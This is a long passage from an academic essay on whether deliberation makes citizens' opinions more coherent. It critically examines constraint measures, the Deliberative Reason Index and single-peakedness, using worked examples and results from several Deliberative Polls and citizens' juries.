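Some combinations of opinions conflict. If Ruth wants higher public spending, lower taxes and less borrowing, no government can give her all three unless the economy grows quickly enough to pay for them. A discussion that led people to give up one of these wishes would strengthen the correlations among their answers and leave them with preferences a government could act on. Constraint also helps people vote. Someone who agrees with a party on most issues can use its name to choose a representative, but someone who agrees with one party on the economy and another on crime has to compromise.

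Some evidence about people with mixed views also supports the defence. Converse argued that few of them had private reasons for the mixture, because their answers were unstable. Freeder and colleagues found similar instability among people who disagreed with their party. Noise may exaggerate this result, but it seems unlikely that many people hold unusual positions that they have reasoned through carefully.

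Ruth could still be one of them. Her support for both wind and nuclear power follows from a single principle and some facts about carbon, and she can explain it. A party might put those policies on opposite sides because it has members in the coal industry or a history of campaigning against nuclear weapons, but neither gives her a reason to change her mind. Someone like Ruth may even look like a moderate when her answers to several questions are averaged. Freeder and colleagues found that people who did not know the parties' positions gave more extreme answers to individual questions than others did, but had less extreme average scores because their liberal and conservative answers cancelled out. Researchers who looked only at the averages could not distinguish between those people, Ruth, and someone who wants a compromise on everything.

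Packages of opinions also differ between countries more than they should if they followed from logic. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares socially liberal views with positions on the economic left and right across 96 countries. The median correlation within countries was 0.01, and it was positive in 52 per cent of them. Noisy answers could shrink a correlation towards zero but would not systematically reverse its direction. In about half of these countries, a person who learned to combine social liberalism with left-wing economics would be going against the local pattern, even if only slightly. The same principle may support a policy in one country and not in another because circumstances differ, but it is hard to believe that people in about half of these countries have misunderstood what their values imply about economics.

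Because researchers calculate constraint across people, the measure can also miss real coherence. Suppose half of the participants in a poll judge energy sources by their effect on the climate, and their support for wind power and for nuclear power has a correlation of 0.6. The other half follow the parties, and the correlation among them is −0.6. If the two halves have the same averages and spread, the correlation in the whole group is zero, even though everyone's opinions are well organised. If the weekend's deliberation then persuades every participant to support both kinds of power equally strongly, their answers no longer vary, so no correlation can be calculated.

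For these reasons, a rise in constraint is at best indirect evidence that people have become more coherent. Researchers would learn more from a second kind of constraint that Converse described, which is whether changing one opinion leads a person to change others. Deliberative events suit this research because they change so many opinions. Organisers could choose at random which groups discuss nuclear power, then ask everyone about gas-fired power stations, which no briefing or speaker had mentioned. If people who had come to support nuclear power because of its low emissions also turned against gas, they would have made that connection themselves.

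## Whether policy choices follow people's values more closely

A weekend of discussion might lead a participant to ask whether her support for a benefit cut fits her view that nobody should go hungry. Researchers can measure consistency between values and policy choices by testing whether people's stated values predict their policy positions better after deliberation than before. They can also compare pairs of people to see whether those who agree on the reasons also agree on the policies.

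### Values and opinions in the EuroPolis poll

The EuroPolis Deliberative Poll brought together 348 people from across the European Union for three days in May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, to discuss immigration and climate change. Researchers surveyed them in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August, and surveyed a control group of 729 people in April and August. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) found that participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more favourable to the EU, while the control group did not. Sanders tested five explanations for these shifts, including greater knowledge and pressure to conform, and found none satisfactory.

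In *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, Smets and Isernia predicted each of the participants' opinions from a predisposition, meaning a more general and lasting attitude. They used hostility to immigrants, on a scale from 1 to 5, for opinions on immigration, how strongly people felt European for EU membership, and left-right position for climate change. The table shows the slopes from their models, which adjust for education. The first figure means that people in the control group who were one point more hostile to immigrants rated immigration 0.77 points higher as a cultural threat, on a scale from 0 to 10.

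| Opinion | Control group, April | Control group, August | Participants, April | Participants, August | Extra change among participants (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration is a cultural threat | 0.77 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.39 | −0.19 (0.20) |
| Immigration is an economic threat | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.07 (0.20) |
| EU membership is beneficial | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.05 (0.03) |
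| Growth matters more than the climate | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.10 (0.10) |

Smets and Isernia concluded that deliberation strengthened the influence of predispositions on opinions about immigration. The slopes linking the two were much steeper among participants than in the control group, but they were already steeper in April, before the event. A better test compares how much the slopes changed in each group, and that difference was not significant for any of the four opinions. For cultural threat, the slope rose more in the control group. Smets and Isernia suggest that an election campaign can act as "deliberation in disguise", which might explain this rise.

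The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. On economic threat, the 95 per cent interval for the extra change runs from about −0.32 to 0.46, and a change at the upper end would have made the participants' slope over 40 per cent steeper.

Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because response noise affects slopes too. Random error in people's opinions leaves the slope the same on average, but random error in their stated values flattens it:

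observed slope = true slope × reliability of the value measure

If deliberation raised the reliability of the values measure from 0.60 to 0.75, the estimated slope of policy choices on values would become 25 per cent steeper, even if no one connected their values to policies more closely.

The hostility scale is also an imperfect measure of values. It includes a policy question, whether the children of illegal immigrants should be able to attend public school, and a factual one, whether immigration increases crime. The slope therefore partly measures how consistent people's opinions about immigration are with each other. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, this consistency hardly changed either.

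### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

The best-known measure based on pairs comes from Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*. They argue that people who have deliberated well can still disagree, but that their disagreement about policies should be in proportion to their disagreement about the reasons. This resembles meta-agreement, which is agreement on the dimension along which the options differ, but it concerns the link between reasons and policies. They calculate their Deliberative Reason Index as follows:

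1. Each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, taken from public debate, from "most agree" to "most disagree". These considerations include values, factual beliefs and personal experience.
2. Each participant ranks a set of policies, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation *r* between their ratings of the statements and the correlation *q* between their rankings of the policies.
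4. They plot each pair on a graph, with *r* on one axis and *q* on the other. Pairs that agree equally on both lie on the diagonal line *r* = *q*. Other pairs lie at a distance of |*r* − *q*|/√2 from it.
5. They average these distances and rescale the result.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the rescaled score in terms of the gap between the two correlations:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |*r* − *q*| across all pairs)

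A group scores 1 if every gap is zero, 0 if the average gap is 0.5, and −1 if the average gap is 1. Lower scores are possible because a single gap can be as large as 2, although Flechtner gives −1 as the minimum. Niemeyer and colleagues say most scores fall between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ruth and two neighbours, Ben and Carla, each rank five statements about the empty plot in their town, giving 1 to the statement they agree with most. They also rank five possible uses for the plot, giving 1 to the use they like best.

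| | Ranks of statements 1 to 5 | Ranks of uses 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ben | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 |
| Carla | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 2, 1, 3 |

The index uses Spearman's rank correlation. For five items, this is 1 − *D*/20, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between two people's ranks. Ruth's and Ben's ranks for the statements differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so *D* is 4 and *r* is 0.8. Their ranks for the uses differ by 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, so *D* is 16 and *q* is 0.2. They agree closely on the reasons but not on what to build, and the gap between *r* and *q* is 0.6.

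After a discussion, Ben changes his ranking of the uses to 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Nobody else changes anything.

| Pair | Statements (*r*) | Uses before (*q*) | Gap before | Uses after (*q*) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ruth and Carla | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average gap | | | 0.60 | | 0.27 |
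| DRI | | | −0.20 | | 0.47 |

The group's score rises by 0.67, although Ben and Carla now disagree strongly about the plot. Ben had mostly shared Ruth's reasons but Carla's preferences, and now he shares Ruth's preferences too.

### The Bloomfield Track and eighteen other forums

A real citizens' jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland, Australia, improved almost as much. It spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors rated statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas such as the Daintree" and ranked five options, from closing the road to covering it with bitumen. Their score rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

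Before the jury met, most pairs of jurors agreed more about the considerations than about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this gap on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who shared many concerns. By the end, jurors agreed about as much on the options as on the considerations.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums they analysed, and 11 of those rises were significant at the 5 per cent level. The average rise was 0.113, from a starting point of about 0.32. Scores rose more in forums that spent time on group building at the start, for example by having participants agree on their own rules for discussion. Scores did not rise more in longer forums.

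Only two control groups completed the survey twice, and together they provide a comparison for three of the forums.

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, Sweden: briefed on rules for discussion | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala: made its own rules and had mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala: control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
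| Australian control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

All three deliberating groups improved more than their control groups, which is the best evidence that the event itself raises the score. But the Uppsala control group's score fell by 0.12 without any event, so a change as large as the average gain can occur by chance or because of something in the news. The Australian jury's final score was roughly what its control group's had been from the start.

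The number of participants also makes the pooled evidence look stronger than it is. Niemeyer and colleagues calculate a score for each person by averaging the gaps in all the pairs that include that person, and their main analysis uses two such scores for each of 387 people. These scores depend on one another. In the example, Ruth's score rises from 0.10 to 0.60 because Ben changed his mind. The 387 people, who completed both surveys, were just over half of the 722 who took part in the forums, and they may have been more engaged than the rest.

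### Scores from random answers

People who answer at random can score well above zero, because two random sets of answers usually have correlations near zero on both the considerations and the policies, so the gap between the correlations is often small. With 30 statements, a group answering at random would score about 0.1 on average if there were five policies and about 0.4 if there were ten, because correlations between longer random rankings stay closer to zero. Comparing scores from forums that used different surveys is therefore risky, though comparing scores from before and after the same event is safer.

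Francesco Veri, who helped develop the index, made a related criticism in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026). Veri simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. The simulations correlated each statement with each policy across people, then compared the two halves of the group. With random answers, these correlations get closer to zero as the group grows, so larger groups scored higher. The figures therefore do not apply directly to the version based on pairs of people, where the length of the survey matters more.

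Veri proposes a correction for cases in which both correlations are below 0.2. The printed formula is probably wrong, because it shrinks the gap in these cases, which would raise the score, while the corrected scores that Veri reports for random answers are lower. The correction made little difference to the results of five Swiss events. In Winterthur, for example, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.52 with the correction and from 0.22 to 0.54 without it. A 56-person event about health costs showed almost no gain either way.

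Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software package for calculating the index, *deliberr*, includes another check. It shuffles the data thousands of times to break any link between considerations and policies, then counts how often a shuffled group scores at least as high as the real one. This would also identify a group that scored well only because everyone agreed about everything, since shuffling would hardly lower its score.

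Less noise in people's answers can raise the index even if nobody reasons differently. Suppose two people's true views correlate at 0.8 on both considerations and policies. If their ratings of the considerations have a reliability of 0.9 and their rankings of the policies only 0.5, the observed correlations will be about 0.72 and 0.40, a gap of 0.32. If a weekend of attention to the policies raises the reliability of the rankings to 0.8, the second correlation would rise to 0.64, the gap would fall to 0.08, and the index for this pair would rise from 0.36 to 0.84. Researchers could check for this by repeating the survey a few weeks after the event, but the pooled results compare only one survey before each event with one after it.

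### A group can be consistently wrong

A group can score high even if nobody's policy choices follow from their values. Suppose everyone in a group says that preventing climate change matters most, but also ranks building new coal power stations as the best policy. If their other answers match too, every pair has *r* = 1 and *q* = 1, and the group scores 1, the maximum. If one member then realizes that coal is a bad way to prevent climate change and moves it to the bottom of her ranking, the score falls.

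The index's designers partly intended this. In *Deliberative reason index*, a methods chapter, Niemeyer and Veri describe the score as a property that emerges from the group. Niemeyer and colleagues want a measure that involves no outside judgement about which policies are good or which reasons support them. They also think people reason badly alone and much better together, because others will ask them to explain apparent contradictions. Good discussions may work this way, and such questioning would probably catch the mistake about coal. But researchers can't use the index to check whether it did, because that would require them to judge which policies the considerations support.

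The score can also rise because everyone adopts the same account of which reasons matter. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower it, because people would move towards agreement on policies without agreeing more on considerations. This is true only of pairs that already agree at least as much on policies as on considerations. The Bloomfield jurors started out agreeing more on considerations than on policies, which Niemeyer and colleagues say is typical of many of their cases. If two jurors have an *r* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.1, and one copies part of the other's policy ranking until *q* is 0.6, their gap falls from 0.5 to zero. Conformity could therefore have produced some of the gain in Bloomfield, the study's most striking case.

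Niemeyer and colleagues' stronger reply is that, in their plots for the Uppsala groups, pairs who continued to disagree about both considerations and policies also moved closer to the diagonal, which pressure to agree would not explain. People also answered the survey in private, so they had no social reason to conform. This is good evidence against simple conformity, but people may still have learned from the briefing or the experts which reasons go with which policies. Two opposing camps could both learn that concern for the reef goes with closing the road and concern for access goes with upgrading it. They would still disagree, but pairs from opposite camps would lie closer to the diagonal.

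Niemeyer and colleagues argue that an expert would have to be implausibly comprehensive and persuasive to impose one framework on people with diverse views. They report no sign that expert framing drove the changes, and add that there is nothing wrong with accepting an expert's framework after reflection. They accept that information alone can improve scores and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. An expert framework might well help Ruth, but her score would be the same whether she had examined the framework or just remembered it.

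The survey also gives participants a framework, because they see its list of considerations before they deliberate. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of considerations and policies must be complete. If Ruth prefers a library because her father learned to read in one, and no statement covers this, she may look inconsistent with people who share her other views. She would look more consistent if she started using the listed reasons instead of her own.

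Flechtner's own study shows why researchers should also measure how varied a group's views are. It covered 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI language models, on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, and mainly on the less ethically contested topics. The models' initial answers were about a third as diverse as human participants'. A group whose members already share both reasons and policies will have small gaps without having reconciled any differences, so Flechtner measures diversity separately. Human participants usually become more alike as they deliberate, so the same check is useful for them.

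### When people change their values to fit a policy

Ben could also have improved the group's score by keeping his original ranking of the plot's uses and swapping only his ranks for the second and third statements, so that his reasons looked more like Carla's.

| Pair | Statements after (*r*) | Uses (*q*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Ben | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ruth and Carla | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
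| Ben and Carla | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The average gap is again 0.27, and the score again rises from −0.20 to 0.47. But this time Ben may have found reasons for what he already wanted, whereas in the first version he worked out what his reasons implied.

Niemeyer and colleagues think that a shared understanding of the issue should stop people from choosing information to suit their own ends. That might work against arguments nobody else accepts, but Carla already holds Ben's new reasons, so the group has no cause to object to them.

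Some of the Bloomfield statements would make this kind of adjustment easy. One was that laying bitumen on the track would benefit the environment, and another was that everyone in Queensland is better off for having such a road. A juror who had decided to support an upgrade would almost certainly agree with both more than before. When statements are this close to the policies, jurors can bring their considerations and rankings into line without consulting a deeper value.

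People's reasons can change while their choices stay much the same, as happened at the Dutch pension fund's event. Any members who switched from citing a moral reason to citing direct benefits may have learned something about what sustainable investments achieve, or they may have picked up a more respectable argument for the same choice.

Researchers could test for this adjustment by combining considerations measured before the event with policy rankings measured after it. Ben's combined score would be 0.47 if he changed his ranking to fit his reasons, but would stay at −0.20 if he changed his reasons to fit his ranking. The EuroPolis data allow a similar test, using predispositions measured in April to predict opinions measured in August. Smets and Isernia instead took predispositions and opinions from the same survey, so a steeper slope could have come from a change in either.

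A low combined score would not prove that people were rationalising. One Bloomfield statement claimed that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs. A juror who heard good evidence against this should change that rating but might reasonably still prefer the same option for other reasons. Researchers would therefore need to analyse factual statements separately from values. Jurors who changed their factual beliefs in line with the evidence probably learned something. If they changed their values towards whatever supported their initial first choice, rationalisation would be the more likely explanation.

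## Whether rankings line up along one dimension

A group can lack a coherent preference even when each of its members has one. Suppose Ruth, Ben and Carla have each settled on a ranking of three uses for an empty plot.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | library | playground | car park |
| Ben | playground | car park | library |
| Carla | car park | library | playground |

Ruth and Carla prefer the library to the playground, Ruth and Ben prefer the playground to the car park, and Ben and Carla prefer the car park to the library. Every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described majority cycles like this in 1785.

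A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the three neighbours first choose between the library and the playground, then put the winner against the car park, they get a car park. If they start with the playground and the car park, they get a library, and if they start with the car park and the library, they get a playground. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such problems undermine the meaning of democratic decisions.

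Unanimity would solve the problem, but discussion hardly ever produces it in large groups. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the more modest possibility that deliberation brings people's rankings closer to fitting a single line, even if people still disagree about which option is best.

### Why single-peaked rankings prevent cycles

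Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed along one shared line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favourite in either direction. Suppose the line runs from library to playground to car park. Ruth's ranking fits because her favourite is at one end and she likes the other options less the further they are from it. Ben's fits because his favourite is in the middle. Carla's does not fit because her favourite is the car park, but she prefers the library to the playground, which is nearer to the car park.

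When three options are arranged along a line, a person's ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last. Each of the three neighbours ranks a different use of the plot last, so whichever use is in the middle, one neighbour's ranking doesn't fit.

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles. Suppose an odd number of people stand in the order of their favourite options, and the person in the middle likes the playground best. In a vote between the playground and any option to its left, the middle person and everyone standing to the right vote for the playground, and together they form a majority. The same argument works for any option to its right, so the playground beats everything else. The argument can then be repeated on the remaining options until the majority has a complete ranking.

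The winner is the middle person's favourite, which makes it a natural compromise. A rule that picks it also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. Someone whose favourite is to the left of the winner could change the result only by pretending to favour something to its right, which would make the outcome worse for them.

Any single ranking without ties is single-peaked on some line, such as one that lists the options in the person's own order of preference. This is true even if the person chose the order at random. Single-peakedness is therefore a property of groups, and researchers can learn little from it about whether any particular person has thought coherently.

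A group can also avoid a cycle by chance. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives an example that also applies to the empty plot. If a fourth neighbour, Dan, shares Ruth's ranking, the library beats the playground by three votes to one and ties with the car park, so neither beats it. If Dan misses the meeting, the cycle returns. When rankings are single-peaked, nobody's absence can create a cycle.

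### How close a group comes

In a group of any size, a few people will almost always have rankings that don't fit. Researchers therefore measure proximity to single-peakedness, *S*, which is the largest share of the group whose rankings fit the same line:

*S* = *m*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of people in the group and *m* is the number whose rankings fit the best line. Suppose 100 people rank the three uses of the plot as follows.

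| Ranking | People | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| library, playground, car park | 30 | car park |
| playground, library, car park | 20 | car park |
| playground, car park, library | 15 | library |
| car park, playground, library | 15 | library |
| library, car park, playground | 12 | playground |
| car park, library, playground | 8 | playground |

Of the 100 people, 20 rank the playground last, 30 the library and 50 the car park. A line with the playground in the middle therefore fits the rankings of 80 people, one with the library in the middle fits 70, and one with the car park in the middle fits 50. The line with the playground in the middle fits the most people, so *S* = 0.80.

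*S* can't fall to zero if everyone has a strict ranking. With three options, at least one option must be last for no more than a third of the group, so putting it in the middle gives an *S* of at least 2/3. For *k* options, the minimum is:

*S*min = 2^(*k* − 1) / *k*!

The numerator is the number of rankings that fit a given line. In such a ranking, the last choice must be at either end of the line. Once it is removed, the next-to-last choice must be at either end of what remains, and so on until one option is left. The denominator, *k*!, is the number of possible rankings. If people are spread evenly over all possible rankings, every line fits the same share of people; otherwise, some line fits a larger share.

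The minimum score is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. A score of 0.67 is therefore the lowest possible with three options, but halfway between the minimum and a perfect score with four.

A high *S* makes cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out. List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings of three options and found that groups with a higher *S* were more likely to have a winner. But suppose that in a group of 100, 49 people rank the library first, the playground second and the car park third, another 49 rank the playground first, the car park second and the library third, and the last two share Carla's ranking. *S* is 0.98, yet the library beats the playground by 51 votes to 49, the playground beats the car park by 98 to 2, and the car park beats the library by 51 to 49.

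### Thirteen issues before and after deliberation

List and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after nine Deliberative Polls on thirteen issues. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned six of the polls to find out how people wanted them to meet demand, for example by building fossil-fuel plants, building wind or solar plants, conserving energy or buying power from elsewhere. Three of these six also asked people to rank broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The other polls concerned Australia's choice of head of state, changes to the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

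The researchers classified the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention they had already received. They expected deliberation to have less effect on salient issues, because people had already discussed those in everyday life.

| Salience | Issues | Options | Mean *S* before | Mean *S* after | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas energy policies, New Haven revenue sharing | 7 | 4 | 0.486 | 0.627 | 0.141 |
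| Moderate: Texas energy goals | 3 | 4 or 5 | 0.308 | 0.424 | 0.116 |
| High: Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport | 3 | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | 3 to 5 | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.101 |

*S* rose on eleven of the thirteen issues. The sampling distribution of *S* is unknown, but nine of the changes were statistically significant by the researchers' rough standard errors.

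The results fit the prediction about salience, but every high-salience issue had three options and every other issue had at least four. List and colleagues allowed for the different minimums by expressing each score as a share of the distance from the minimum to 1. On this measure, the mean score rose by 0.212 on low-salience issues and 0.149 on moderate ones, and fell by 0.014 on high-salience ones. This adjusts for the difference in room to improve, but it can't separate the effect of salience from that of the number of options. The gap between low and moderate salience depends on one case, New Haven revenue sharing, where *S* rose by 0.288. Without it, the mean rise on low-salience issues would be 0.117.

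Some of the overall rise may come from people who had no favourite before the event. By List and colleagues' definition, someone without a most preferred option can't have a single-peaked ranking but is still counted in *n*. In the three Texas polls that asked about both policies and goals, only 451 of 678 participants gave a first choice among the energy policies before the event, compared with 655 afterwards.

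The published counts allow *S* to be recalculated using only the respondents who gave a first choice. Mean *S* on energy policies in these three polls then falls from 0.59 to 0.54, instead of rising from 0.39 to 0.52. Across all thirteen issues, the mean rise shrinks from 0.101 to about 0.05. The recalculated rise is about 0.05 on low-salience issues, 0.11 on moderate-salience ones, and close to zero on high-salience ones.

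People who had a favourite at the start did not necessarily move further from a shared line, because those who joined them later may have had the least settled rankings and lowered the average. Forming a preference may also be a benefit in itself, as it was for the members of the Dutch pension fund who started with no opinion, but *S* is supposed to measure a different benefit. This correction makes little difference on New Haven revenue sharing, where *S* still rises by 0.25.

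None of the thirteen issues produced a cycle that left the group without a winner, before or after deliberation. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections too. Deliberation may therefore have reduced a risk that was already small. But it changed the winning option on eight of the thirteen issues.

### Whether people had just come to agree

If everyone adopted the same ranking, *S* would be 1, so List and colleagues checked whether growing agreement explained their results. They added up the squares of each option's share of first choices, which gives the probability that two people drawn at random, with replacement, have the same favourite. This probability rose on only four issues and fell by 0.046 on average. On revenue sharing, it went from 0.318 to 0.308 while *S* went from 0.515 to 0.803.

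List and colleagues concluded that people had come to agree more about what the disagreement was about. The revenue-sharing figures support this interpretation, but the other results are less clear. The three largest falls in agreement were on energy policies in the Texas polls where many people gave a first choice only after deliberating. Their answers could have both made first choices more varied and raised *S*.

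First choices also don't show whether people agree on which options are bad. If everyone thinks the car park is the worst use of the plot, *S* is 1 however they rank the other two. With four options, agreement on the worst one guarantees an *S* of at least 2/3, twice the usual minimum. A group could therefore reach that score just by agreeing on the worst option, without ranking the others along any shared dimension.

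The line that fits best may not correspond to any meaningful dimension. List and colleagues suggest that people could plausibly place the energy policies on a line from environmental to economic benefits. But after one Texas poll, the best line ran from wind and solar power to coal, conservation and then natural gas. It is hard to think of a dimension that puts coal between wind power and conservation, and that line fitted only half the participants. The best line changed between the two surveys on eight of the thirteen issues, so the scores before and after often measured fit to different lines.

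### Larger gains among the well informed

For ten of the issues, List and colleagues had enough factual questions to divide participants into two roughly equal groups by how much they knew after the event. *S* rose by an average of 0.147 in the better-informed group and 0.052 in the other, and it rose more in the better-informed group on every issue.

On the three high-salience issues, average *S* was flat, but it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. The fall was largest in Australia, where participants ranked three possible heads of state: the Queen, a president chosen by parliament and a president elected directly by voters. The best line had the directly elected president in the middle before the event and the president chosen by parliament in the middle afterwards.

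Many of the less informed participants still had rankings that fitted the old line, and their group's *S* fell from 0.860 to 0.682. *S* can fall when people move from one shared line to another at different speeds, even if they would all eventually fit the new one.

The Australian change probably came from the event. Among 227 people who had answered the first survey but did not attend, the best line and the winning option stayed the same when researchers interviewed them again. Both were also the same in a new national sample of 3,439 people surveyed after the referendum.

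The comparison by knowledge is weaker evidence that learning raised *S*. The researchers used final scores because people who already knew most of the answers could show little improvement, even if they learned a lot. But final scores also reflect people's prior education and interest in politics. Someone who follows politics closely might have ended with a more conventional ranking without learning more than anyone else at the event.

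### Changing the order of discussion in New Haven

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, report an experiment that gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. They ran it within the New Haven poll, where participants discussed both local issues over a weekend in March 2002. The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the airport that afternoon, and another eight to discuss them in the opposite order. On Sunday, everyone discussed both issues again.

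Participants ranked three options for the airport: expanding passenger flights, keeping them as they were, or ending them. On revenue sharing, they ranked full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. These options have a more obvious order than the Texas energy policies.

The 132 participants ranked the options by telephone before the event, then on paper after the first session and at the end of the weekend. The table shows *S* for each half of the sample.

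| Issue | Half of the sample | Before | After first session | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Discussed it first (68 people) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Revenue sharing | Discussed the airport first (64) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Airport | Discussed it first (64) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Airport | Discussed revenue sharing first (68) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

After the first session, *S* on revenue sharing had risen by 0.31 among the half of participants who had just discussed it and by 0.07 among the other half. The text of a preprint gives the larger increase as 0.21, but this must be a slip, because its table shows a rise from 0.47 to 0.78. A rise of 0.31 also fits the whole sample's increase from 0.52 to 0.70 much better. After the other half had discussed revenue sharing too, their score rose by 0.21, while the first half's fell by 0.02.

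The switch from telephone to paper could have changed people's rankings by itself, since it is easier to put four options in order when they are all on the page. In an ordinary before-and-after comparison, any such effect would look like an effect of deliberation. But both halves switched at the same time, and both had received the same briefing materials and had the same opportunity to discuss the issues at home, so none of these things can easily explain why *S* rose so much more in one half. The switch also can't explain the later rise of 0.21, which took place between two paper questionnaires.

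The size of the effect is less certain. The half that discussed revenue sharing first happened to start with a lower score. Comparing only the scores after the first session gives a difference of 0.15 between the halves, with a standard error of about 0.08. Farrar and colleagues calculated their standard errors by resampling individuals, but members of a small group hear the same arguments and influence one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The best reason to believe the result is that the pattern appeared again when the halves swapped issues.

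Knowledge changed in a similar way. During the first interval, correct answers to two questions about revenue sharing rose from 24 to 64 per cent among the half of participants who discussed it, and from 27 to 34 per cent among the other half.

People's ratings of the options also changed. Support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control rose by 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, among the half who had just discussed revenue sharing and hardly changed among the other half. One sentence in the preprint swaps the two groups' results, but its table and J-PAL's summary of the study, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, both show the shift in those who had discussed the issue.

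Discussing the airport had little effect on *S*. *S* rose by 0.01 in the half that had just discussed the airport and by 0.06 in the half that had not. Farrar and colleagues think this was because people already knew the issue well. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Their explanation fits the pattern across the Deliberative Polls, but the airport question also had fewer options and left less room for *S* to rise. The study covered only two issues in one town, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

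The published article, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), also checks individual coherence, which *S* can't measure. It tests how well people's ratings of the options predicted which of two options they ranked higher. The predictions improved on two of the three comparisons. For voluntary or encouraged sharing against compulsory sharing, for example, a measure of fit rose from 0.099 to 0.371. However, this check compares everyone's telephone answers with their paper ones, so it lacks the protection that the random order gave the main result.

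### Simulated deliberation

Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that deliberation among simulated voters tended to bring their preferences closer to being single-plateaued, a looser pattern than single-peakedness that allows a voter to have more than one equally good favourite.

*Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) replicates some of their results and explains how the model works. Simulated voters take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, the others adopt a ranking somewhere between their own and the one they heard, and those with a stronger bias towards their own view move less. This can raise *S* even though the voters have no concept of a dimension and never exchange reasons.

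Sahrani then built a model in which voters also have beliefs about where each candidate stands on several policies. The voters repeatedly average their opinions and beliefs with those of other voters, giving more weight to people they trust. This model also produced fewer cycles and a higher *S*. Since *S* rose whether or not the simulated voters had any beliefs about policy dimensions, a rise in *S* among real people does not by itself show that they have come to see an issue in the same terms.

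## Why rankings line up: shared understanding, copied rankings or less noise

When *S* rises after a discussion, participants may have come to see the options in the same terms. They may instead have copied the rankings of experts or confident speakers, or given fewer random answers. Researchers calculate *S* from the rankings alone, so they need other evidence to tell these explanations apart.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

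Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make people's policy preferences single-peaked. John Dryzek and Christian List's 2003 article *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* took up the idea and argued that deliberation can promote the conditions for meaningful group decisions. The proposed mechanism is meta-agreement, in which people agree on the dimension along which the options differ without agreeing on which option is best.

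*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) divides the process into three steps. Suppose a town has to choose between coal, gas, wind and solar power.

1. Participants come to see the choice as a trade-off between low cost and cleanliness.
2. They agree on where each option stands. In this town, the order from cheapest and dirtiest to most expensive and cleanest is coal, gas, wind, solar.
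3. Each participant picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it.

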